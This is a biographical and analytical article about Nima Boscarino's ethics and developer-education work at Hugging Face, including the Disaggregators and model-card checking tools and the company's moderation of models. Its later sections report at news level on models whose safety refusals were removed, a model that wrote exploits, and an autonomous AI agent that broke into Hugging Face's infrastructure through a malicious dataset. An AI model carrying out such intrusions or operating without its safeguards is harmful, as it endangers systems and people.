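# Nima Boscarino: developer education, ethics tools and open machine learning at Hugging Face

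## From programming teacher to ethics engineer at Hugging Face

Nima Boscarino is a software engineer and teacher from Vancouver, Canada, who worked on AI ethics at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. They taught web programming before that, and later began a doctorate in Communication and Science Studies at the University of California, San Diego. At Hugging Face they wrote tutorials, worked on two tools for examining datasets and model documentation, and co-signed a statement on how openly AI developers should share their models. This record is of interest because it shows ethics work inside an AI company at the level of code, demos and lessons. But the record is thin, and several of its main items list four or more names, so it is often unclear who did what.

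Most of the Hugging Face work is on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's website where anyone can publish and download AI models, datasets and demos. Ambreen Khan compares the Hub to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, in a beginner's guide for freeCodeCamp. The comparison is close, since *Hugging Face Ecosystem* (2026) describes the Hub as a collection of "Git-like" repositories, folders that keep a history of every change. They come in three kinds. A model repository holds the model's configuration and its weights, the numbers set by training. A dataset repository holds data. A Space is a small web application, usually a demo where a visitor types a sentence or uploads a picture and sees what a model does with it. Omar Sanseviero, who built Hugging Face's team of developer advocates (employees who help outside programmers use a company's tools), writes that the number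 of Spaces grew from 500 to more than 400,000 in about two years.

A model repository has a model card, a document that states the model's intended uses, limits, training data and test results. Whoever publishes the model writes the card, so its quality depends on that person's care. In May 2022 Hugging Face let users comment on any repository and propose edits to it, and the first use it suggested was improving what model cards disclose about ethical biases.

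### Teaching in Vancouver

Boscarino has a computer science degree from Simon Fraser University. They began in applied physics and switched after taking a compulsory programming course. They told this story to Lighthouse Labs, a coding bootcamp, around the time they became a full-time instructor at its Vancouver campus in January 2019. They had spent the previous year there as a part-time instructor and mentor.

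Boscarino started teaching at Canada Learning Code, a partner organisation of the school, first as a mentor and then as an instructor. For that organisation, they travelled across Canada and taught at conferences for primary and secondary school teachers.

Boscarino had done theatre in high school and treated lecturing as a kind of performance. They wanted lessons to be interactive and entertaining, and gave four or five lectures on a Kanye West theme. Students do much of their learning alone, Boscarino said, but they have to feel motivated to do it, and a lecture can supply the motivation. They openly acknowledged that the course involved days from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. and a good deal of mental stress, but said a bootcamp, unlike solitary study, offers a group of people going through the same thing. They advised beginners who felt they ought to build something useful to start with something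 silly.

Asked what was most rewarding about the job, Boscarino answered that "technology is very empowering". They had in mind people who already care about a cause and, by learning to code, can act on a problem they want to fix. In this view, power comes from being able to use the tools. The answer leaves out the people on whom others use the tools, who became a subject of Boscarino's later work. That omission does not deserve much weight, since the interview introduced a new instructor to prospective students and AI did not come up.

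### Job title and first work at Hugging Face

Nima Boscarino's GitHub profile lists their job at Hugging Face as "Ethics Engineer", without dates. Much of their work from 2022 is what a developer advocate does, and they may have held that title first. This is unconfirmed, because the profile does not use the title and Sanseviero's account of building the advocacy team does not mention Boscarino. When they joined is also unconfirmed.

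The earliest dated work is a tutorial of 13 July 2022, Hugging Face's *Building a Playlist Generator with Sentence Transformers* (2022). Its code loads files from Boscarino's Hub account, which identifies Boscarino as the writer. The tutorial mentions that Boscarino had recently published the playlist generator, and then a reflection on learning through projects. The reflection is almost certainly "Liftoff! How to get started with your first ML project", a post for beginners in Boscarino's list of articles, since Hugging Face's *Playlist Generator Dataset* links the generator to a blog post at the address "your-first-ml-project". Boscarino was therefore writing for the company's blog by early summer 2022, though this doesn't prove employment there at that date, because the blog also publishes guest posts.

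The playlist generator follows the advice Boscarino had given at Lighthouse Labs. It is a slightly silly project that can teach a beginner a serious technique. A user types a phrase such as "Running wild and free" and gets back nine songs whose lyrics are close to it in meaning. The program turns text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. The model Boscarino picked reads at most 512 word pieces at a time and ignores the rest. They found this was often too little for a whole song, so they split the songs into verses and embedded each verse separately. The program also embeds the user's phrase and finds the 20 nearest verses. Several may belong to one song, so it drops the duplicates. Boscarino found by trial that 20 verses almost always left at least nine different songs.

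Boscarino wrote in the tutorial that they chose the embedding model arbitrarily from a group of suitable ones, because the project needed only rough similarity and no particular score. They released the verse embeddings but kept the lyrics private, without giving a reason. Readers could therefore rebuild the search from the published files but could not read the songs.

Other traces of teaching are harder to interpret. Nima Boscarino's Hugging Face profile lists twelve organisations, which are shared accounts for groups on the Hub. They include a classroom test account and accounts for Vancouver ML and two 2022 research conferences, NAACL (on language processing) and ECCV (on computer vision). Conferences can use the Hub to present their papers. ICLR's *Hugging Face Demo Site* describes a page for the machine learning conference's 2024 meeting, which listed all accepted papers with links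 to their models, datasets and demos, and where authors could claim their papers and discuss them. Boscarino's role in the two 2022 accounts could have ranged from setting them up to joining as a member.

Hugging Face lists 14 Spaces, 35 models and 14 datasets on Boscarino's own account, the most recent from August 2022 to March 2023. They include image classifiers called "butterflies" and "dog_food", a tool that generates the frames between two pictures, and a Space called "WEAT". WEAT usually stands for the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether a language model associates, for example, women's names with family and men's names with careers. If the Space does what its name suggests, it measures social bias with the same kind of embeddings that the playlist generator used for songs. Many of the Spaces no longer run.

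### Explaining federated learning with Substra

The latest dated item in Boscarino's list of Hugging Face articles is *Creating Privacy Preserving AI with Substra*, a post of 12 April 2023 by four authors. It does not specify what each contributed. It addresses the problem that hospitals and research centres hold records that could together train a good medical model, but privacy rules and commercial secrecy keep those records apart. Federated learning gets around this by sending the model to the data.

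NVIDIA FLARE's *What is Federated Learning?*, the documentation of another toolkit for the method, describes the basic cycle. A central server sends a starting model to every participant. Each participant trains it on local data and sends back its changes to the model. The server combines the changes into one shared model, for instance by averaging them, and sends it out for the next round. After several rounds, the shared model has been trained on every dataset without any of the datasets being moved.

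Substra is open-source software for running such a network. Owkin, a company in medical AI, developed it, and the Linux Foundation for AI and Data now hosts it. On top of the basic cycle Substra has a system of permissions and a tamper-proof log, which the white paper *Substra* (2019) sets out in detail. With hospitals as the data owners, training goes as follows:

1. Each hospital runs a node, its own computing and storage, and registers its dataset there with a short script that opens the files.
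2. The partners agree on an objective: the data format, the test examples and the formula that will score the models.
3. Each hospital lists the organisations that may process its data, meaning train on it without receiving it. A separate permission covers downloading, and no dataset ever gets that one, apart from anonymised samples for building prototypes.
4. A researcher submits a training task that names a dataset, an algorithm and, if there is one, a model to start from. Every node keeps an identical copy of a ledger, a log that no single member can alter. Code in the ledger checks the permissions and rejects the task if the researcher's organisation lacks the right to process any of the items.
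5. The hospital's node runs the task on its own machines and produces an updated model. The model can leave; the records stay.
6. A further task trains the updated model at the next hospital. Alternatively, several hospitals train at once and a pooling step merges their results.
7. A testing task scores the finished model on examples kept apart from the training data.

The new model inherits its permissions from its ingredients, so by default only organisations on all of their lists may process it. If a dataset's owner admits organisations A, B and C, and an algorithm's owner admits B, C and D, only B and C may process a model trained from the two. This matters because a trained model is worth money, and a hospital that kept control of its records but not of the model would give away much of the records' value.

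The joint post leaves out most of this machinery and teaches through a demo. Hugging Face and the Substra maintainers built a Space in which visitors change how data samples are distributed and watch a simple model respond. According to the post, a model that learns from several sources "almost always performs better" on fresh data than one that learns from a single source. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to join a network, but it does not show what the partners lose by keeping their data apart. Measuring that loss would require a third model trained on all the data in one place. The post also cites evidence from MELLODDY, a project in which ten competing drug companies trained shared models for drug discovery. Substra's code repository cites the same project as an example of real use.

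The post is more confident about privacy than the white paper. It calls federated learning "naturally a privacy-first approach" because data never leave their source. But a model retains traces of its training data. The white paper acknowledges this risk and names two kinds of attack: model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data from the model, and membership attacks, which try to find out whether a given person's record was in the training set. A permission list limits who could attempt either attack, but a partner with legitimate access to the model could still try. The post mentions secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor) and multi-party computation (joint calculation on inputs that stay secret) as further layers of protection, but doesn't explain to beginners what leak they are meant to prevent.

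### The Ethics and Society regulars

Boscarino also belonged to a group of Hugging Face staff who called themselves the "Ethics and Society regulars". The group introduced itself on 22 September 2022 in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1*, which Margaret Mitchell signed as "Meg" on behalf of the group. Mitchell had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, and her MIT Technology Review biography lists her as Chief Ethics Scientist at Hugging Face.

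She described the regulars as an open group of people from across the company who met as equals. "We believe it to be critical that we are not a dedicated team," the newsletter reads. The group reasoned that every department makes ethically loaded decisions, so everyone has to share the responsibility and learn what is at stake. If one team handled the subject, the others could treat it as somebody else's job. For a similar reason, the group declined to publish a general list of values and promised to explain its thinking project by project.

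The arrangement has an obvious weakness that the newsletter does not discuss. An open group of equals has no evident authority to hold back a release, and when everyone is responsible, it is hard to say who should have caught a mistake. In place of authority, the newsletter offers tools and rules: a code of conduct, content guidelines, software for measuring skews in data and carbon emissions from training, and a button, new that week, for reporting a model or Space on ethical or legal grounds. An engineer who could build and explain such tools had a clear place in a group like this.

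Hugging Face had no dedicated ethics team, but some employees worked on ethics as their job. Mitchell and Boscarino had "ethics" in their job titles, and Tech Policy Press lists Giada Pistilli, a philosopher who oversees the company's content moderation policy, as Principal Ethicist. Irene Solaiman is Head of Global Policy, according to her biography for SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. Yacine Jernite is a researcher who has written on AI regulation for the company. All five signed the third newsletter, on openness, in March 2023, together with Elizabeth Allendorf and the researcher Sasha Luccioni.

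The signatories changed from issue to issue. The fourth newsletter, from June 2023, dropped Boscarino and Jernite and added Nazneen Rajani and Nathan Lambert. The missing name is weak evidence that Boscarino had left Hugging Face by then, because Jernite's name was also missing and he kept publishing for the company that summer.

An October 2025 retrospective from Hugging Face (2025) complicates the claim that there was no team. It celebrated three years of a "Machine Learning and Society team" and dated its start to June 2022, three months before Mitchell's newsletter. The team grew out of BigScience, an open research project that Hugging Face hosted from January 2021 to May 2022. More than a thousand people took part in the project, designing large language models and studying their social effects. When it ended, some of its Hugging Face members wanted to continue that kind of research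 inside the company. By the retrospective's count, they had since produced more than 60 pieces of work on the environmental cost of AI, people's control over how it affects them, and the economics and regulation of the field.

The regulars and the Machine Learning and Society team overlapped. Giada Pistilli signed newsletters with the regulars, Polytechnique Insights lists her as a member of the team, and her Hugging Face profile lists the retrospective among her articles. Most likely, a small research team existed from the start, and the regulars were a wider group around it, open to engineers and anyone else who wanted to come. If so, Mitchell's statement was true of the wider group, though a reader in 2022 could easily have thought it described the whole company. The retrospective doesn't mention the regulars or Boscarino, so it is unknown whether Boscarino also belonged to the research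 team.

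## Two tools for examining datasets and model documentation

Boscarino's ethics work at Hugging Face included two software tools. Disaggregators, from late 2022, is a Python library that labels the rows of a dataset by group, such as age or gender. The Model Card Regulatory Check, from spring 2023, searches a model card for information that the European Union's AI Act would require. Both are prototypes that look for patterns in text, so they run quickly but can easily produce wrong results.

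### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose a developer tests a medical model on 1,000 questions, 800 about younger patients and 200 about older ones. The model answers 95% of the first group correctly but only 70% of the second. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 correct answers, so the developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 90%. A hospital that reads only this figure will not learn that the model is wrong six times as often on questions about older patients.

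Disaggregated evaluation avoids this by calculating a separate score for each group. However, text datasets rarely record whom each passage is about, and sorting thousands of passages by hand is slow. The Hugging Face demo of Disaggregators presents the library as a way to help with this sorting. Its introduction rightly calls equal performance across groups "one form of fairness", since a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still harm one more than the other. For example, a lender's model could be right 90% of the time for both women and men, but err by refusing women who would repay and approving men who wouldn't.

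### Disaggregators

The library's README, its introductory file, lists Boscarino as the contact. This suggests a leading role but does not establish who wrote which part, and Hugging Face's package page describes the library as "community-driven".

A user works with it as follows:

1. The user names the column that holds the text and picks one or more modules. Each module deals with one kind of group.
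2. The module searches the text of every row for clues.
3. It adds a column for each of its labels and enters true or false for every row.
4. The user counts the rows under each label or, after running a model on them, works out the model's score for each label. The library does not score models.

The README's example sentence is "They went to the park." The pronoun module has three labels, and it marks this sentence false for she/her, false for he/him and true for they/them. These values are correct, but don't show whether "they" refers to one person or several.

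The other built-in modules rely more on guesswork. The continent module uses a program that picks out place names and finds their countries, then looks up each country's continent. The age module uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to find expressions of time, since spaCy treats a phrase like "45-year-old" as a kind of date. The gender module checks the text against gendered words from an existing research dataset and has only two labels, male and female. A fifth module, for religion, has labels only for Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Christianity, so it marks a passage about Hindus as false for all four.

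Users can change these categories. The demo replaces the standard age groups with eight that the US National Institutes of Health uses to index medical literature, from infants to people over 80. The code defines them with a list of labels and a list of the ages that separate the groups. A 50-year-old patient then counts as middle-aged and a 70-year-old as aged.

Users can also write their own modules. The demo's example classifies files by whether they use tabs or spaces for indentation, a choice programmers have long argued about. Its one-line rule labels a file "tabs" if it contains a tab anywhere and "spaces" otherwise, even if the tab is a single stray one or the file has no indentation. It is a good teaching example because it is funny and short enough for a beginner to copy, and it also lets a careful reader see how much the result depends on the rule.

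The demo applies the library to parts of three datasets:

- **LAION** consists of images and captions, and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion learned from it. The demo sorts the captions by continent.
- **MedMCQA** consists of questions from medical entrance exams, many about an imaginary patient. Meta included it in the training data of Galactica, a language model for science. The demo sorts the questions by age and gender, and by combinations such as older women.
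- **The Stack** is a collection of more than six terabytes of program code. Besides tabs and spaces, the demo compares two ways of writing components for web pages.

For each dataset, visitors can see a chart of the proportions and ten random rows with a given set of labels. All three datasets serve as training data, and the demo does not test a model on any of them. It therefore shows how to count groups, which can show that a dataset contains few older women, but it does not compare scores, although its introduction gives that comparison as the reason for the library.

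The tool's makers warned of many false positives in LAION, partly because fashion companies name products after cities and countries. They also found false positives in MedMCQA and described the age and gender modules as at a very early "proof of concept" stage.

Such errors matter more for testing than for counting. If the age module in the invented medical example wrongly labelled 100 of the 800 younger patients as older, the "older" group would have 300 questions, with 140 + 95 = 235 correct answers, or 78%. The developer would then measure a gap of about 17 percentage points between the groups instead of the true 25. Random labelling errors usually shrink a gap in this way, so when a developer finds no difference between groups, bad labels may be the reason.

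An outside tutorial, Argilla's *Add bias-equality features to datasets with disaggregators*, contains clear labelling errors. Written for users of a data-labelling program, it applies the age and gender modules to news stories and prints the results for five of them. The age module labels a Reuters story about Mexico's central bank as both "child" and "youth", and one about the Trump administration as both "child" and "senior". It most likely mistook dates or lengths of time for people's ages. The tutorial does not comment on these results.

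Argilla suggests using the labels to balance a training set, which is reasonable if the labels are good. It also suggests keeping only texts without any labels, on the assumption that they are free of the biases in question, but these texts can still be biased. A text can be demeaning to women without containing a word on the list, or the module may have analyzed it incorrectly.

Disaggregators seems to have remained a prototype. According to the demo, more sophisticated methods would follow, but the tutorial, revised for a later version of Argilla's software, still describes labels that depend on word matches.

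### The Model Card Regulatory Check

The Regulatory Check is a Space, and its public history is better evidence of authorship than a contact line. Hugging Face's *model-card-regulatory-check* lists 30 commits, or saved changes, by two contributors, and the latest is Boscarino's. On 23 March 2023, Boscarino accepted a change to the introductory text from a colleague, meg, in *Intro description wording change suggestions*. Judging by her newsletter signature, meg is probably Margaret Mitchell. If she is the second contributor, Boscarino wrote most or all of the code. There is no record of who had the idea or who chose the legal provisions.

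The app deals with Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers the information that must accompany a high-risk AI system. The Act was still a draft at the time, and the app follows the version that EU governments agreed on 25 November 2022, according to *Model Card Regulatory Check*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

A visitor can pick a model on the Hub, upload a model card or paste in its text. Model cards are Markdown files, which are plain text with simple marks for headings. The app runs four checks, covering intended purpose, general limitations, computational requirements and evaluation. Each check looks for particular headings and shows a green tick for a pass or a red stop sign for a fail. Failed checks open automatically to show the details. A visitor who disagrees with a result can press a button that saves the card to a private dataset, so the makers can use it to improve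 the tool.

The app's code on Hugging Face includes a list of limitations. The tool reads only English and requires cards to follow a very strict layout. It can misread HTML, the markup language of web pages. It also ignores the block of machine-readable data at the top of a card, where developers often put test results, so a developer who reports results only there can fail the evaluation check. In the change history, one change made a check work for a single model, BigScience's T0pp, and the last added test cases for another. Boscarino seems to have dealt with layout problems by adjusting the rules to fit real cards one at a time.

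It is unclear whether an empty section passes. According to the OECD entry, each check verifies that headings are present, in which case a heading with nothing under it would pass. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a study by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues for the 2025 AIES conference on AI ethics, used a card scanner from Hugging Face's ethics group that was almost certainly this one, and describes it as detecting whether sections "have been filled out". The change history of Hugging Face's *model-card-regulatory-check* gives the study's description some support. One change to the tests is titled "Handle bleed-over issue", which makes most sense if the program collects the text under a heading and had been including text from the next section.

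Placeholder text probably passes the scanner, at least in some forms. Some training programs create a model card automatically, with "More information needed" under the standard headings. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote their own filter to remove such phrases, which suggests that the scanner did not catch them all. Their list includes a general instruction to make users aware of the model's risks, biases and limitations, which looks like a warning but identifies no specific risk.

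Even a perfect filter would leave a larger problem, because a check for headings cannot distinguish a careful answer under "Limitations" from "none known" written by a developer who never looked for any. It would also fail a model card that describes the model's failures at length under the heading "Where this goes wrong". *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a later tool that uses a language model to evaluate a detailed model card against several policies at once. This should cope better with unusual headings and empty phrases, but a tool that reads only the card cannot determine whether the developer ran the tests described there.

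The catalogue entry gives two arguments for the Regulatory Check, which are probably the makers' own, since the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. The first is that a quick automatic check could save small companies and inspectors some of the cost of compliance, which may be tens or even hundreds of thousands of euros for a high-risk system. The saving is likely to be small, because most of the work is testing the system and managing its risks, and very little is checking whether a document has the right headings. The second is that developers have more reason to write a good model card if the same card serves both users and regulators. This argument is more persuasive, and it depends only on regulators accepting model cards as evidence, not on the app working well.

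The web developer Baldur Bjarnason linked to the catalogue entry on 17 May 2023 and praised the company's ethics team for an "amazing job" (Bjarnason (2023), in *Model Card Regulatory Check*). Boscarino may also have tried to automate the check. The name of a repository of theirs from about the same time, Hugging Face's *model-card-webhook-test*, suggests a program that runs whenever someone edits a card. The app was still running in May 2024, but by that November it only displayed an error. Its code had not changed since about spring 2023. The OECD entry lists no use cases, so the tool's most extensive use may well have been the research scan by Chakraborti and colleagues, which covered hundreds of thousands of repositories.

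### Article 13 as adopted

The EU published the final Act in July 2024. Article 13 now uses the term "deployers" for the organisations that put a system to use, where the draft had "users". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to understand its output and use it properly, and it must come with clear instructions. The instructions must state who the provider is, what the system is for, how accurate it is and what risks are known or foreseeable. They must also describe the human oversight measures, the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and maintenance, and, where relevant, how deployers can collect and read its logs.

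The four checks cover only part of this list and omit the provider's identity, human oversight, maintenance and logs. The list also includes the system's performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate, so disaggregated evaluation is a legal duty in those cases. The Regulatory Check has no separate check for it, although Disaggregators could have helped developers produce the figures.

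Article 13 also applies to high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, whereas the app examines model cards, which describe models that may end up in many systems or none. The app's example cards describe BLOOM, RoBERTa, CLIP and DistilBERT, models that other developers build on. Even if a card for RoBERTa passes all four checks, a company that turns RoBERTa into a hiring program must still write its own instructions.

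As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 13. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028.

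One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A green tick from the Regulatory Check never created that presumption, and in 2023 its makers had no agreed standard for judging whether a section was good enough.

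### What developers document on the Hub

The study by Chakraborti and colleagues indicates how much there was for such a tool to find. In June 2024 the Hub held 700,072 model repositories. The researchers kept the 456,545 that looked ready for use, for instance because they came with instructions or stated their task. Of these, 15.9% had some form of evaluation, 2.2% (about 10,000 models) had anything on risks and limitations, and 0.7% reported carbon emissions. The figure for risks is much lower than in an earlier study, which the researchers attribute to their removal of placeholder text. They did not judge whether the remaining sections were adequate, so the share of models with a useful account of risks must be smaller.

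They then asked whether developers who evaluate their models are also more open about risks. For this they used 7,092 projects with public training data and a known model size, an unusually open group in which 7.9% documented risks. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that relates the odds of an outcome to several factors at once:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (evaluation present) + other factors

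Here p is the probability that a card covers risks, and the other factors include team size, popularity and the amount of training data. The estimate for b was 0.913, and e^0.913 is about 2.49, so a model with an evaluation had roughly two and a half times the odds of also having a section on risks. The researchers call such models 149.2% "more likely" to have one, but that figure is the increase in odds, not probability. A 6% chance would rise to about 14%, rather than the 15% their wording implies. The difference is small because the probabilities are low. The result does not show that running evaluations makes people write about risks, since a conscientious developer may do both.

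Among 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, the relation was reversed. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher had 53% lower odds of documenting risks. The researchers suspect that competition for rank draws effort away from everything else. Only about 70 of the models documented risks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the finding is evidence against the hope that the most capable developers will also disclose the most. Subject matter made no clear difference, as models trained on medical data were no more likely than others to have a section on risks.

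This may partly reflect who publishes on the Hub. Individuals had contributed nearly 88% of the usable models, while larger teams were more likely to document risks. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing of a card among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", who studies how technology and society affect each other and is needed for the sections on bias and risks. A person who publishes a model alone has to fill all three roles.

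## Ethical openness and later research on consent

In March 2023, the Ethics and Society regulars explained how to decide which models to restrict in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Under their approach, which they called "ethical openness", people should share models openly, with safeguards fitted to each case. In 2024, only about 2% of the usable models on the Hub included any information about risks, so model cards gave Hugging Face little help in deciding which ones to restrict.

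The newsletter's suggested citation lists nine authors in descending order of contribution, with Boscarino third, after Irene Solaiman and Giada Pistilli. The closing line has only five names, with Boscarino's second. Boscarino evidently did a good part of the work, but there is no record of which part, and the views in the newsletter are the group's.

### The case against all-or-nothing release

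The group argues that publishing models gives many people the power to work on AI that reflects their own needs and values. People from different backgrounds can also examine the models and notice harms the developers missed. This matters because these harms often fall hardest on minorities and depend on the setting.

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to watch for abuse and close accounts, which a company keeps when it runs the model on its own servers. The group concedes that openness "faces the tension of less risk control".

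A model that writes insults can help a researcher train a filter for abusive messages, but it can also help someone send them. The group therefore rejects an "all-or-nothing" view of release, in which developers either give a risky model to everybody or keep it to themselves, and wants more ways to control how people share and reuse a model. A developer could, for example, let researchers download it after they state their purpose.

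The group judges a model by where it came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Use is the hardest of these for a host to learn about, because Hugging Face can count downloads but can't see what someone does with a model on their own computer.

Some of the safeguards were already in place in March 2023. Staff wrote detailed model cards for the most downloaded models, monitored the discussion boards and studied which models and datasets people were most likely to misuse. They also promoted Responsible AI Licenses, which let people use a model freely except for listed harmful purposes. BLOOM, the language model from the BigScience project, has such a licence. The licence gives a developer grounds to act against a known company that breaks the terms, but it is of little use against an anonymous user.

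### Six categories drawn from Spaces

The group also wanted to promote good examples, so that developers could see a realistic alternative to harmful habits. It sorted them into six categories:

- Rigorous work looks for failures, protects privacy and tells users about a project's limits, whether or not they are technical.
- Consentful work supports the self-determination of people who use a technology or whom it affects.
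- Socially conscious work applies technology to social, environmental or scientific causes.
- Sustainable work looks for ways to make machine learning less damaging to the environment.
- Inclusive work widens the range of people who build AI and benefit from it.
- Inquisitive work exposes inequities and power structures, and challenges the field to rethink its relationship to technology.

The group derived the categories by analyzing Spaces that users submitted, according to Hugging Face's page about its ethics work. The page's examples of rigorous work include tests that report results by group and demos of models whose failures vary by gender, skin type or age. The page also features Disaggregators, the dataset tool that Boscarino worked on.

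Starting from existing projects kept the categories concrete and gave beginners a working example of each. But it limited the categories to the kinds of ethics work that people had already turned into demos. For example, a developer who decides not to build a system after talking to the people it would affect has nothing to put in a Space. The group did not publish how many Spaces it examined or how it sorted them, so it is unclear whether others would have arrived at the same six categories.

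The categories are also used to praise projects, and a project needs to fit only one of them. A face recognition program that is equally accurate for every skin type could count as rigorous even if nobody in its database had agreed to be included.

### What happens to a flagged model

For harmful work, the group relied on reports from users. The reporting button, which dated from September 2022, covered models, datasets, Spaces and discussions by the time of the third newsletter. A report goes through these steps:

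1. A logged-in user flags the repository and explains what is wrong with it.
2. The report opens a conversation in the repository's community tab, where other users can read it and join in.
3. The owner responds. Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports, especially detailed ones. Moderators can close a discussion that turns hateful or abusive.
4. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers four responses. It can show the model less in the trending tab and in feeds, ask for gating (so that users must request access or accept conditions before downloading), ask the owner to make the model private, or disable access.

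Hugging Face can lower a model's visibility or disable access on its own, but it starts by asking the owner to gate a repository or make it private. The owner of a gated repository also decides which access requests to approve. Gating therefore works well for a risky model published by a careful research group, but not when the owner is the problem.

The newsletter does not define "high risk", set a deadline for a decision or explain how an owner can appeal. A group that judges case by case needs some discretion, but without published criteria an outsider cannot tell whether it treated two similar models the same way.

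Public discussion means a developer can correct an honest mistake and others can learn from it, but it suits technical faults better than personal harm. A woman who found a model made to produce naked pictures of her would have to log in and describe the problem where the model's publisher could read it. The newsletter offers no private way to report it.

A milder remedy for violent and sexual content is the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which any user can propose adding to a card. Once the owner accepts it, visitors see a warning, which they can click through or turn off in their settings. The tag helps visitors avoid content they do not want to see, but it does not help the people it depicts.

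Boscarino came across the reporting process at least once. Hugging Face's list of their public activity includes a thread titled "Report : Legal issue(s)", which another user opened in about April 2023, within weeks of the newsletter. It seems to have received 11 comments. The list does not show the repository or the outcome, so the thread is evidence only that people used the button.

### Downloaded copies and unreported harm

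The main objection to the process is that it acts too late. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that developers lose control of a model once they release it. All four of Hugging Face's responses affect only the Hub. Disabling access to a model, for example, prevents further downloads, but anyone who already has a copy can still use it or upload it again under another name. Gating a model on its first day may therefore prevent more harm than removing it after a month, but the process described in the newsletter begins when someone reports a model that is already public.

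The process also depends on someone noticing the harm and wanting to report it. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European watchdog, published a test of leading image tools on the Hub. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% had any moderation, but this figure must come from a larger sample, since 3% of nine is less than one. The summary of Moon (2026), *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, extends the finding to most of Hugging Face's models, which goes too far because many of them don't make images.

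Even so, these were leading tools, so they probably did not remain available for lack of attention. People who want such pictures have no reason to report the tool that makes them, and a woman shown in one may never learn which model produced it. User reports are therefore least likely to work when the victim is not a user.

The Hub's growth makes this worse, because a public conversation about each doubtful model takes as long as it did before. The Hub hosted about 700,000 models in June 2024. By July 2026 it hosted three million, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), a news agency report on the same study, which urged the company to strengthen its moderation.

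### Models without safeguards

In the same month, the Hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*. The tags mean someone has removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Only about one model in 460 has such a tag. Hugging Face could list them all by searching the public tags, so the difficulty is deciding whether to allow them.

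The company's content policy prohibits models intended to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company removed a version of the capable open-weight model GLM-5.3 that the version's publisher had advertised for offensive cyber operations. 何 reports that other models from the same publisher, labelled as unrestricted, remained. Some models that other developers openly offered for attacks also remained, which suggests uneven enforcement.

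Another problem is that the policy depends on what a model is for. A model without safeguards can help with an attack even if its card never mentions hacking. If Hugging Face mainly removes models whose publishers state a harmful purpose, publishers have a reason to describe their models vaguely, which defeats the purpose of a model card.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in the tests.

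As of November 2026, the Hub had a written prohibition and had enforced it against at least one model, but thousands of models without safeguards remained available. Stokel-Walker considers enforcement more pressing since Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

### What defenders of open release reply

The best argument for tolerating such models comes from security work, where safeguards that block questions about an attack also block people trying to prevent it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing safeguards, maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, is more persuasive because he accepts that the models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, even though he sees clear risks in releasing them for free and wants Hugging Face to discuss its hosting policy.

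In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Gil (2026), in *Hugging Face*, the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion, probably a GLM model, judging by the address of a Next Web article that Gil links to. If so, the company benefited from the same open family of models from which it removed a dangerous version three months later. That is a good argument for publishing capable models, but a weaker one for removing their safeguards, unless the ordinary version would have refused to help.

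The company had made a broader case for openness in a March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy. According to Ghosh, a researcher at Hugging Face, it argued that open systems and open science make AI more efficient, more widely and reliably adopted, and more secure. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so the submission is advocacy, though the company's response to the July 2026 intrusion later gave the security claim some support.

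Removing the models might also achieve little. Anyone who has the original weights and a program like Weidmann's can remove the safeguards at home, so taking down the finished versions mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to make their own. This may do little to prevent cyberattacks, since serious attackers have the skill and patience. It could help considerably with tools that undress a classmate or colleague, because many of the people who misuse them probably want something that works immediately. Judging case by case, as the newsletter proposes, would then mean much stricter treatment of image tools than AI Forensics found.

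The AI researcher Andrew Arditi also wants a middle course between models under their developers' full control and models with almost no limits. He calls for research on customising models without removing all their safeguards. This is close to the newsletter's position, but it puts the safeguard in the model, so every copy would include it, though a determined user could still remove it.

### Doctoral study at UC San Diego

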